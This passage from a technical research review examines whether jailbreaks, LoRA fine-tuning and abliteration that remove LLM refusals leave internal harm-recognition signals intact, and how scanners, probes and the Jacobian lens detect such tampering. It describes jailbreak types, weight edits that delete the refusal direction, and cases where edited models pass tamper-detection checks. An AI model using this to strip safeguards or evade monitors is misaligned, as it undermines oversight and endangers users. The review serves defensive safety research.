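where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.8, a loss of 4 units along the refusal direction would show up as a loss of 3.2 units of harm signal. With a cosine of 0.1, it would show up as only 0.4. A builder who measured a middle layer might therefore report suppression when only refusal had changed.

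The strength of the harm signal also depends on where in the text it is measured. Chua and colleagues computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply, then tested three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Reworded requests lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal high, and requests disguised as code lowered both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, the harm signal was strong for the first two kinds and weaker for the code.

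No one had fine-tuned these models to comply, but an organism might show the same pattern, with a low reading at the end of the request and a normal one a few words into its reply. The later reading calls for some caution because harmful and harmless replies differ in subject and vocabulary, and the direction may partly detect those differences.

If harm recognition survives and only its link to refusal is broken, strengthening the link should restore refusal. HARC is a training method built on a related idea. It uses a LoRA adapter to make both signals strong on harmful prompts, with a loss that includes

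$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, and $m$ is the target for both. The average jailbreak success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. This only weakly supports the disconnection view, because the full loss also trains the model to write refusals and raises the harm signal itself, and either effect could have caused the improvement. Chua and colleagues tested the method only against prompts, and did not try to repair a model fine-tuned to comply.

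### After training on harmful requests

The most direct evidence comes from comparing models before and after such fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers the models had generated themselves, and computed the loss on the answers alone. They don't say whether they used LoRA. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data. For those requests, they averaged the score $s$ over all layers at the last token of the request and found it "almost unchanged", even as the number of training examples grew. They show this in a graph but give no numbers.

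The result covers only harmful requests, so it could have been the same even if harmless requests had moved closer to them. Averaging over layers could also hide a fall in a few of them. Because the models had written the training answers themselves, learning to give those answers may have required unusually little internal change.

More surprisingly, much of the refusal signal also survived. Zhao and colleagues computed the difference in activations, at the last token of the input, between harmless requests and the harmful requests that the models now accepted. Adding this difference to the activations for harmless requests still made the models refuse, though slightly less often as the training data grew. Fine-tuning may therefore disrupt refusal at least partly after the point where researchers usually measure the harm and refusal signals.

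Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of damage in LoRA organisms in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained rank-16 adapters on up to 100 harmful examples, using six chat models from four families. After training on 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of harmful test requests, down from at least 91%. The researchers also fitted a harm probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned version. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run.

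These figures overstate the probe's performance because it was fitted on the same prompts. On fresh prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC was between 0.824 and 0.942. A classifier given only the prompts' words, not the model's activations, reached 0.813, so the probe may be partly detecting vocabulary. The scores had also shifted as a group, so at its original threshold the probe was at most 60% accurate in 49 of the 72 cases, where guessing would give 50%.

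Lee and colleagues then fitted new probes to three base models, which had never had safety training, and to the chat models made from them. The AUC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs correspond to separations of about 1.9 to 2.2 and 2.3 to 2.8 standard deviations, so chat and safety training added only about half a standard deviation. Fine-tuning could therefore remove everything that training added and still leave a probe with an AUC above 0.9.

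### Where the damage moves

Lee and colleagues ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same text to find out where refusal breaks down. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, doing this at layer 12 almost never restored refusal, but doing it at layer 15 brought the refusal rate back to 77–91%. Activations from an unrelated harmless prompt did not have this effect.

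The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when they received the original activations. The fine-tuned model's activations at that depth lacked something needed for refusal, although a probe could still detect harm from them. Restoring only the original refusal direction recovered little refusal in Llama, so more was missing than the signal along that direction.

Freezing the layers up to this point protected refusal only when there was very little harmful data. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples, so that the adapter could change only the layers above. Refusal still fell to 1% or less, and the layer at which the original activations restored refusal moved from 15 to 27 or 28. In the other five models, refusal also stayed near zero, and the corresponding layer was two to nine layers above the frozen part. With five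 harmful examples, the frozen Llama model kept nearly all its refusals, but with 25 it lost them.

The frozen models are the clearest case in this research of harm recognition being disconnected from refusal, because the adapter cannot change the harm signal in the frozen layers and the models still comply with harmful requests. The signal may have changed in the retrained layers above, so a probe placed there might give a different result.

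Some replies from the frozen models also suggest that these models still recognize harm. Across all six, 30% of replies contained no standard refusal phrase but were harmless according to Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, compared with 7% without freezing. Two thirds of these replies contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. In one, the model repeated a request for a data-stealing program and then called it illegal and unethical. A search for refusal phrases would have counted that reply as compliance.

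### How much moral information refusal uses

A model can represent far more about right and wrong than it uses when deciding whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson studied this in four open chat models without fine-tuning any of them to be harmful. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from throughout its training.

In OLMo, three directions that distinguish moral from neutral text were almost fully formed by the end of the first long round of training. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not move them further. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model, which suggests that chat training largely created it. Because the refusal direction is newer, later fine-tuning might well undo it and leave the moral directions in place.

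A probe fitted before the rotation would measure only about three quarters of the gap between moral and neutral text, even if the gap had not shrunk. Ordinary chat training could therefore look like partial suppression of the ethical signal.

Reblitz-Richardson next took 42 pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements. For each pair, the experiment copied part of the activation from one request into the other and measured how far this shifted the internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement. The table gives each shift as a fraction of the shift produced by copying the whole activation.

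| Number of moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more of the moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Copying the harm direction alone had an effect of 0.33 on refusal. On this evidence, refusal in OLMo depends mostly on harm and on information outside the moral directions. The difference from moral judgement is uncertain, because its 95% interval, based on 42 pairs, runs from −0.07 to 0.39. OLMo also refuses few requests to begin with, only about 17% at the highest severity level in one test.

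Reblitz-Richardson got a different result for Llama-3.1-8B, where copying moral directions at layer 12 had about as much effect on refusal (0.85) as on moral judgement (0.79). The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive, and the evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is only correlational.

The disconnection argument may fit OLMo better than Llama. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo, refusals stopped and accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%. In Llama, removing it lowered that accuracy from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Training a Llama model to stop refusing might therefore also damage its moral judgement, even if the same training leaves OLMo's intact.

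### What an "ethical signal" may be measuring

A component that responds to moral text may be responding to its moral content, to the need for a judgement of any kind, or to a word such as "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group described things that were simply good or bad. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

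Liga and colleagues gave 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models the phrases with and without "morally" at the end. They had already found the ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that most affect each model's moral answers. These heads mattered just as much for the other kinds of judgement. With "morally" in the prompt, their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about matters such as manners and prudence, with a 97.5% interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90.

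The models do rely on these heads. On 400 everyday scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. But an organism that had lost the function of these heads would probably also be worse at judging rudeness and recklessness, so it would be misleading to say it had lost a specifically ethical signal.

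Sparse autoencoder features were even less specific. The features that had seemed moral responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a moral phrase. Across 14 dictionaries of features, their average response to descriptive phrases ending in "morally" was 70% to 99% of their response to moral ones. Removing the word cut the response to moral phrases to between 1% and 33% of its former level. A builder who tracked these features could find the "ethical signal" intact in an organism that had lost all moral understanding, as long as the test prompts contained "morally".

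The models nevertheless hold some specifically moral information. When asked to categorise a phrase, they gave the annotators' category the highest probability for 81% to 92% of prompts. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging a direction tied to moral words weakened the moral judgement by 2% to 11% and affected other judgements less or not at all. To show that fine-tuning has weakened an ethical signal, a builder would have to find a larger loss on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence, with the same wording around both.

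### Whether a readable signal still works

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To show that a direction affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. The five studies differ in whether they include this test and in which models it was run on.

| Study | What the researchers read | What they changed | Fine-tuned to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
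| Zhao and colleagues | Harm and refusal signals, before and after fine-tuning | Harm and refusal directions in the original models, and a refusal direction computed after fine-tuning | Yes, LoRA use not stated |
| Chua and colleagues | Both signals, in prompts and replies | Mainly the weights, through a LoRA adapter that strengthens both signals | No |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Angles between harm, refusal and moral directions | Moral, harm and refusal directions | No |
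| Lee and colleagues | Harm signal | Whole activations, and a refusal direction; never the harm direction alone | Yes, with LoRA |
| Liga and colleagues | Moral features and categories | Attention heads, features and directions | No |

None of these studies changed the harm direction in a model fine-tuned to comply and then checked whether the model's judgement of harm changed. Zhao and colleagues asked their question about harm only in the original models, and after fine-tuning they only measured the harm score. The claim that recognition still works after fine-tuning therefore combines a causal result from the original models with a measurement from the fine-tuned ones.

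Probes separate harmful from harmless prompts well even in base models, which have not been trained to refuse, and a classifier given only a list of the words in each prompt achieves a fair part of that separation. A good probe score in a model organism could therefore reflect information about subject matter that predates safety training, even if fine-tuning had removed whatever safety training added. A defender of the disconnection view can reply that harm recognition consists of this earlier information, and that safety training only connected it to refusal. The high scores in base models fit that account equally well.

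A researcher could help decide between these accounts by adding the harm direction to harmless requests in the organism, its reference model and a matched control, while asking each model the question about harm. Adding random directions of the same size would show whether any change that large has the same effect. If the organism's answers flipped as readily as the reference model's, harm recognition would still be working, at least when the model is asked about harm. If the probe still separated the prompts but adding the harm direction no longer changed the answers, the signal would still be present in the organism but would not affect its judgments of harm.

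Even a positive result would apply only to that use of the signal. OLMo appears to rely on moral information when making judgements but hardly at all when refusing, so a model organism could keep its harm recognition for one purpose and lose it for another. The amount of training may also matter. Zhao and colleagues stopped at 400 examples and Lee and colleagues at 100. The harm signal has collapsed in some publicly released models whose safety training was altered more heavily.

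## When the internal harm signal itself weakens

Some publicly released models barely distinguish harmful from harmless prompts on a standard internal measure. Messenger, of Google Cloud, found them with a scanner that checks whether someone has altered a downloaded model's safety training. Other researchers, using the Jacobian lens, found models in which dangerous requests no longer bring up words such as "illegal" and "unsafe". These results conflict less than they seem to with the evidence that fine-tuning leaves harm recognition in place. Some of the models never had a strong harm signal, and only one of the four small models with LoRA adapters had a weaker reading after training.

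### Scanning a model without asking it to answer

The scanner measures three concepts, each with 16 pairs of prompts. The first set contrasts harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, the second contrasts attempts to override the model's instructions with ordinary instructions, and the third contrasts requests a model should refuse with acceptable ones. For each concept, the scanner tries the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation.

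A model passes if all three separations exceed 3.5 standard deviations. It gets a warning if the lowest is between 2.0 and 3.5, and a critical rating if the lowest is below 2.0. An operator with a clean copy of the model can also compare the two versions. The cosine similarity between their directions must be above 0.8, and their separations must differ by less than 20%. The scanner needs this comparison to detect a rotated direction, because it fits a new direction to every model and a rotation alone would leave the separation unchanged.

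Messenger scanned 14 models with one to nine billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were official chat models, two base models, and five altered models that other people had released. Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and searched the first 250 characters of each answer for refusal phrases. An answer that starts helpfully and ends with a warning would therefore probably count as compliance.

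### Four patterns in altered models

Messenger sorts the results into four classes. The separations below are for the harmful-content prompts.

| Class | Example | Separation | Similarity to the clean direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Two Llama base models | 0.48 and 0.69 | Not given | 88% and 75% |
| Collapse | Two uncensored Llama fine-tunes | 1.32 and 1.38 | 0.38 for the first | 95% and 82% |
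| Collapse with rotation | Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 (clean model 5.67) | 0.55 at the selected layer, lowest 0.30 | 93% |
| Rotation alone | Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 (clean model 4.66) | Average 0.84, lowest 0.70 | 100% |
| Geometry intact, behaviour changed | Uncensored Llama 3.1 8B fine-tune | 5.45 (clean model 5.67) | "Preserved", no figure | 97% |

Messenger calls the collapse class "training removal", but the base models never had any safety training. The two uncensored fine-tunes started from base models and were trained on data without refusals, so they may never have developed a strong signal. One of them apparently descends from the Llama 3.1 base model in the table. The fine-tune's separation is 1.38 and the base model's is 0.69, so if anything fine-tuning strengthened the signal. These results show that a chat model can lack a strong harm signal on this measure, but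 not that fine-tuning can erase one.

An ordinary chat model, as released by its developer, can have the same problem. Mistral 7B Instruct had a separation of 1.39 and complied with 95% of the harmful requests.

The abliterated Llama model is better evidence of a loss because Messenger also scanned the clean model it was made from. Abliteration edits the weights directly, without an adapter, to stop a model from expressing its refusal direction. At each model's best layer, the separation fell from 5.67 in the clean model to 3.33 in the edited one. At the clean model's best layer, the edited model's separation was 2.42. But the uncertainty is large. The 95% intervals, from repeatedly resampling the 16 pairs, run from 4.0 to 10.3 for the clean model and from 1.8 to 5.3 for the edited one.

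It may seem odd that an edit aimed at refusal also weakened the harm reading. The likely reason is that the two directions overlap. Let $v$ be the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in the clean model, and $r$ the refusal direction, scaled to length one. Deleting $r$ from the activations leaves

$$v' = v - (v\cdot r)\,r \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{\lVert v'\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert} = \cos(v', v)$$

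If the edit only changes the direction and the spread of scores stays the same, the fraction of the separation that survives should equal the similarity between the old and new directions. The match was close at the clean Gemma model's best layer, where 85% of the separation survived and the similarity was 0.83. It was only rough at the clean Llama model's best layer, where 43% survived and the similarity was 0.55.

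Messenger attributes the two abliterated models to different mechanisms, because the person who released the Gemma version reported that the standard edit had not worked on that architecture and used a variant. The calculation suggests the models may differ mainly in degree. Both edits could have removed whatever part of the harm reading overlapped with refusal, and that overlap may have been larger in Llama. In that case, the measured drop would be partly or wholly a loss of the refusal signal.

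The uncensored fine-tune with intact geometry fits the disconnection view. Messenger measured its separation at every layer between 20% and 90% of the model's depth and found no value below 4.01, so choosing a different layer would not expose it. Its creator did not document the training. Messenger suggests that the training may have changed only the last stages of the model, where activations turn into words, but has not tested this.

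### Does the comparison catch the rotated model?

The comparison with a clean copy misses the abliterated Gemma model at the layer the scanner would normally use, although Messenger reports that the comparison catches it. At that layer, the similarity is 0.83, above the 0.8 minimum, and the separation is about 15% lower than in the clean model, within the 20% limit, so the model passes both checks.

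The scanner fails the model based on a wider sweep of layers, in which the similarity averages 0.84 and falls to 0.70 in the middle of the model. It therefore catches this model only if a low value at some layer is enough to fail it. Messenger also writes that the similarity is well below 0.8 at most layers, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.84. If 60% of the layers averaged 0.75, the other 40% would have to average 0.975.

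A rule that fails a model when a single layer has low similarity might also fail many harmless models. Messenger reports only one clean comparison, of a model with itself, which gives a similarity of exactly 1. Reblitz-Richardson found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning rotated the moral directions in OLMo by about 40 degrees (a cosine of about 0.77). Harm directions may be more stable, but testing this would require running the scanner on harmlessly fine-tuned models.

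### How well separation predicts compliance

Messenger chose the thresholds using the same 14 models, so testing on those models would overstate the scanner's accuracy. To avoid this, Messenger left out one model at a time, set the thresholds from the other 13 and classified the one left out. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71%. With so few models, a 95% interval for that accuracy runs from about 45% to 88%. The threshold for passing also ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out.

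Two of the four errors are serious, because the abliterated Gemma model and the uncensored fine-tune with intact geometry both passed while complying with nearly everything. The other two are arguably errors in the labels, because both models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests. The thresholds rated Mistral critical although it is an official chat model, and rated the abliterated Llama model critical although it was labeled as a warning.

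Across all 14 models, those with a larger separation tended to comply less. The correlation was −0.546 (p = 0.043), so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was −0.423 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Most of this relationship comes from the contrast between models with a strong signal and models with almost none. Among the six official chat models with separations above 3.5, the correlation calculated from Messenger's figures is only 0.04. The model with the largest separation (8.37) complied with 30% of the requests, while one with a separation of 4.66 complied with 5%. The scanner can help identify a model with no measurable signal, but it is little help in judging which of two models with strong signals is safer.

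Individual separations are imprecise too. Messenger calculated 42 of them, one for each pair of model and concept, and 26 have 95% intervals that include the passing threshold of 3.5. Messenger therefore recommends reporting the lower end of the interval. Judged by that number, five of the seven official chat models, including Mistral, would miss the threshold on harmful content.

### The Jacobian lens

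Messenger's scanner searches for any direction that separates two sets of prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which is used to find words that the model is disposed to output, now or later.

Suppose a researcher nudges the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ by a small amount $\delta$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the last layer's activation at every later token $t'$. For a small nudge, the change is approximately

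$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix of derivatives in front of $\delta$ is the Jacobian. It differs from one text to another because the model may use the same information in different ways. For example, a nudge might raise the score of the word "illegal" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. The average of 2 describes the general tendency. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over tokens and a thousand samples of ordinary text to get one matrix for each layer:

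$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the model's usual final rescaling, and then multiplies by $W_U$, the matrix the model itself uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

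The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Researchers then look at the highest-ranked words. The logit lens is the same calculation without $J_\ell$, so it works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents information in a different form.

The lens can miss concepts that take more than one token to express, and it could also miss information that the model uses but isn't disposed to mention. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model and mainly show the next word in the last few layers.

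Chat training changes what the lens shows. When Gurnee and colleagues compared a chat model with its base model, the lens showed safety-related concepts in the chat model while it was still reading the user's message. Linear probes showed only a small difference between the two models, so the lens may be more sensitive than probes to what safety training adds, and to its removal.

### Danger words before the first word of the answer

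*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) introduced JADR, a test of danger recognition that uses the lens. The researchers used 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. For each prompt, they applied the lens to every layer at the last token before the reply and kept the 100 highest-ranked words. They then counted how many were on a fixed list of 170 safety words in several languages.

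If $T(p)$ is the total count for prompt $p$ over all layers, their main measure is

$$\text{SafetyAUC} = P\big[T(p_{\text{dangerous}}) > T(p_{\text{harmless}})\big]$$

They tested six models: Gemma 2 9B, three sizes of Qwen3, and two altered versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. One of these was an abliterated model. Its counterpart had received extra safety training by reinforcement learning. A second language model graded the answers for harm. These results are for the models at 16-bit precision:

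| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers | Refusals | Safety words per dangerous prompt | Safety words per harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% | 442 | 72 |
| Qwen3 4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0% | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3 4B, safety-trained | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0% | 314 | 64 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% | 220 | 40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% | 487 | 50 |
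| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% | 525 | 99 |

Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that the abliterated model no longer recognizes danger internally. The word list doesn't support such a specific conclusion, because it includes "cannot" and "apologize" as well as "dangerous" and "illegal". A model that still recognized danger but no longer tended to refuse would also produce fewer of these words.

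Another of their measures suggests that the abliterated model still distinguishes the two sets of prompts. They counted words associated with compliance, such as "sure", "step" and "provide", and found that these were more common on dangerous prompts, with an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.497 in the clean model. The abliterated model may be responding to the format of the prompts, since a request for instructions brings up words such as "step", but its activations clearly differ between the two sets.

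The safety-trained model shows that answers can be misleading evidence of whether a model recognizes harm. It recognized danger as well as the clean model did, yet the grader marked about a third of its answers as harmful. Its developers had rewarded both helpfulness and safety and penalized unnecessary refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues report that its answers to dangerous requests all begin by explaining that the request is illegal and then suggest an alternative. A search for standard refusals finds none, and the grader may have mistaken some of the safe alternatives for harmful instructions.

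Prosvirnin and colleagues repeated the test after rounding the models' weights to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which people often do to save memory. At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by no more than 0.011. At 4 bits, it fell by 0.041 in the smallest Qwen3 model and rose by 0.086 in the abliterated one. They suggest that the rounding partly erased the edit and restored recognition.

The paper's own counts make that doubtful. At 4 bits, the abliterated model's count of safety words on dangerous prompts fell from 18.5 to 15.2. SafetyAUC rose because the count on harmless prompts fell further, from 19.1 to 13.5. The model still never refused, and its share of harmful answers fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%, or about nine of 313 prompts.

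### Refusal without readable recognition

In the abliterated Llama and Qwen3 models, refusal and the internal reading fell together. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) found a case where refusal rose while the reading fell. Mosafer trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on four small base models, using DPO on 2,424 preference pairs that favour a refusal over a compliant answer. Mosafer modelled the lens test on JADR but used a different list of safety words and slightly different harmless prompts.

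| Base model | SafetyAUC before | SafetyAUC after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0% | 64% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.489 | 0.513 | 2% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.728 | 0.541 | 5% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.537 | 0.634 | 28% | 99% |

With the adapter, the half-billion-parameter model learned to refuse almost perfectly, but its lens reading fell close to chance. If this holds up, a model can refuse reliably even when, just before it answers, it is not disposed to use words about danger. An auditor who relied on the lens would then raise a false alarm about a model that behaves safely.

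The fall is weakly supported, because it comes from one training run and the reading rose in the other three model sizes. Mosafer also rescored the results 200 times, each time with a random half of the safety words, and the reading was lower after training in only 105 of them. The starting value is also unstable, ranging from 0.467 to 0.728 for the untrained model across the paper's experiments. The rise in refusals doesn't depend on the word list and is much better established.

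Mosafer fitted linear probes to the official base and chat versions of the same model, and the probes reached an AUC of 0.996 on both. The information was easy to decode from the activations of these models, even though the lens did little better than chance on them. Mosafer doesn't report the same test on the LoRA-trained version.

Mosafer also trained adapters with an extra loss term that penalized the model when words about harmful methods ranked highly in the lens reading. These are rare examples of adapters trained specifically to weaken an internal reading of harm, although their training data favoured refusal. The penalty barely changed SafetyAUC, which was 0.553 with the penalty and 0.541 without it in the half-billion-parameter model, and 0.758 either way in the smallest. But the penalty targeted a list of harm words, whereas SafetyAUC counts safety words, so the harm reading may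 have fallen without affecting the score.

### Why other studies find that harm recognition survives

The models differ greatly in how they came to comply or refuse, and most of them are not LoRA organisms.

| Altered model | Type of change | LoRA? | Clean model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uncensored Llama fine-tunes | Training from a base model on data without refusals | Messenger doesn't say | For one, a related chat model |
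| Abliterated Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 models | Direct edit to the weights | No | Yes |
| Uncensored Llama fine-tune with intact geometry | Undocumented fine-tuning | Unknown | Yes |
| Safety-trained Qwen3 | Reinforcement learning | Prosvirnin and colleagues don't say | Yes |
| Four small refusal-trained models | Preference training | Yes, rank 16 | Yes |

Lee and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on finished chat models using at most 100 harmful examples and found that probes still worked. A weight edit or a long round of training from a base model could damage the harm signal more. *Q-realign* (2026), however, reports that fine-tuning markedly reduced the separation between harmless and malicious prompts throughout the layers. One of its two measures is how often a model refuses when the researchers decode its answer from an intermediate layer, so this part of the result concerns refusal more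 than harm.

The studies disagree even about unaltered models, so differences in training can't fully explain their conflicting results. Messenger's two base models have separations of 0.48 and 0.69, which would give AUCs of about 0.63 and 0.69 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Lee and colleagues' probes on base models scored above 0.9, and Mosafer's scored even higher. The method of measurement must account for much of this gap. A trained probe can pick up cues such as vocabulary, while Messenger takes the difference between two averages of 16 closely matched prompts.

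The choice of token could also matter. Messenger reads the final token of the prompt, and Prosvirnin and colleagues read the last token before the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal is clearer at the end of the user's request and the refusal signal is clearer at the end of the formatting tokens that follow. A reading just before the reply may therefore drop sharply when refusal disappears, even if the harm signal a few tokens earlier is unchanged.

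Reusing an old direction makes a loss look larger. At the clean Llama model's best layer, the abliterated version has a separation of 2.42 along its own direction. If the scores vary equally in all directions, the separation along the clean model's direction would be 2.42 × 0.55, or about 1.3. For the abliterated Gemma model, the figures are 4.01 and about 3.3. An outdated direction can't explain Messenger's low separations, because the scanner fits a new one each time. Lee and colleagues did reuse their probes, which if anything would have lowered the high AUCs they found after fine-tuning.

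The last possible explanation is that probes and the lens measure different things. A probe shows that information can be read from the activations, while the lens comes closer to showing what the model is disposed to express, and these can differ. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the lens on Qwen1.5 models that refused equally well after safety training. Before that training, they had trained half of the models on harmful examples, updating all the weights instead of using LoRA.

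Yang and colleagues had a language model judge the role of each highly ranked word, so they could count words for harmful goals and methods separately from words that recognize or control danger. Models with the earlier harmful training generally had more words for harmful goals and methods, though the difference was small, at most 0.106 words per list of 20 on average. These models also became compliant faster when the researchers trained them on harmful examples again. Models with equal refusal rates can therefore differ in how quickly further harmful training makes them compliant. Separating words by role in the same way would make JADR's results easier to interpret.

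Researchers would have to take all the readings on the same models to decide between these explanations. They could start from one chat model and make an abliterated version, a LoRA organism trained to comply and a matched control. On fresh prompts, they would measure separation at the end of the request and just before the reply, along both the clean model's direction and a newly fitted one. They would also score the lens separately for words about danger and words about refusal.

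If the organism lost only the refusal words and still separated harmful from harmless requests normally at the end of the request, its harm recognition would have survived. If the separation fell well below the control's at both tokens, even along new directions, the harm signal itself would have weakened. If probes still worked but the danger words disappeared, the researchers would have to alter the harm direction and see whether the model's judgements of harm change.

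Part of this test could use existing data, because Prosvirnin and colleagues stored the words that the lens produced for every prompt and layer. They could rescore the abliterated model using only the words about danger. If SafetyAUC returned to near 0.97, the apparent loss of recognition would have been a loss of refusal vocabulary. A score still near 0.59 would be much better evidence that the edit weakened the harm signal, although with only 19 safety words per prompt the new score would be noisy.

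## Whether detectors find the weakened signal or only the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations whether or not it weakens the harm signal. A detector developed by comparing one organism with its reference model may therefore flag any adapter, including one that taught the model to write recipes.

### Why any adapter is easy to recognise

Tiny changes add up over thousands of dimensions. Suppose an adapter shifts each of an activation's 4,096 numbers by a tenth of that number's standard deviation, in the same way on every text, and that the numbers vary independently. No single number gives the adapter away. But along the direction of the whole shift, the separation between the two models is

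$$0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$$

which corresponds to an AUC above 0.9999. A probe could reach that score without any information about harm.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) found that linear probes could distinguish the activations of paired LoRA adapters almost perfectly. One adapter in each pair learned correct answers to questions about common misconceptions, and the other learned plausible wrong answers. The study tested five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. In four of them the AUC reached 1.000 within the first three layers, and in the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, it reached 0.9997. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 to 0.84 on the untuned models, so part of the difference lies in the text of the answers.

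The probes may have detected differences between the adapters rather than a sign of dishonesty. As a check, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters for each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes distinguished these adapters from each other with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. In an early version of this check, near-identical activations appeared in both the training and test data, but the result held once Zolfaghari kept duplicates in the same split.

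Zolfaghari calls this difference a fingerprint and argues that it is largely separate from the honesty direction, because the average cosine between the two was below 0.05 in every model. This is weak evidence, because each pair of adapters may have its own fingerprint, depending on how its two training runs happened to diverge. If so, the control pair's fingerprint could have a cosine near zero with the "honesty" direction even if that direction were only the fingerprint of the honest and dishonest pair.

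The probes also worked on school and college exam questions, with an AUC of at least 0.993 in four models and 0.913 in Pythia. They could still be detecting a fingerprint of the fine-tuning, because both tests used the same two adapters.

On reworded versions of the original questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. It made little difference whether the rewording replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on phrasing. But it is odd that the direction carries over to college physics yet fails on paraphrases. The original computing environment had been lost, so the adapters in the rewording test may have had different LoRA settings, which could explain some of the drop.

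Adding the direction to the activations had no clear effect on how often the models answered wrongly, and it often reduced their text to repeated words. These probes show that two adapters differ, but Zolfaghari did not measure a harm signal. The study has one author, but the fingerprint appeared in all five models.

### Ruling out the fingerprint

The first safeguard is to include matched controls, which are fine-tuned in the same way but without weakening the harm signal. A detector that responds only to fine-tuning would flag these too. One organism and one control are not enough, because any two adapters may be distinguishable for reasons unrelated to the harm signal. Running thousands of prompts doesn't help, since every prompt passes through the same two adapters.

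The builder therefore needs several organisms and several controls, trained with different random seeds, and has to test the detector on adapters that were not used to develop it. With few test adapters, a detector can easily succeed by chance. If the test set has three organisms and three controls, a detector that scores adapters at random will rank all the organisms above all the controls one time in 20. With five of each, this happens one time in 252.

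Reworded prompts test whether a detector has learned only particular phrases, and behaviours it has not seen before test whether it has learned the topic of the fine-tuning data. For example, a detector of weakened harm signals should flag an organism whose harm signal was weakened with unfamiliar data, but not one that flatters its users.

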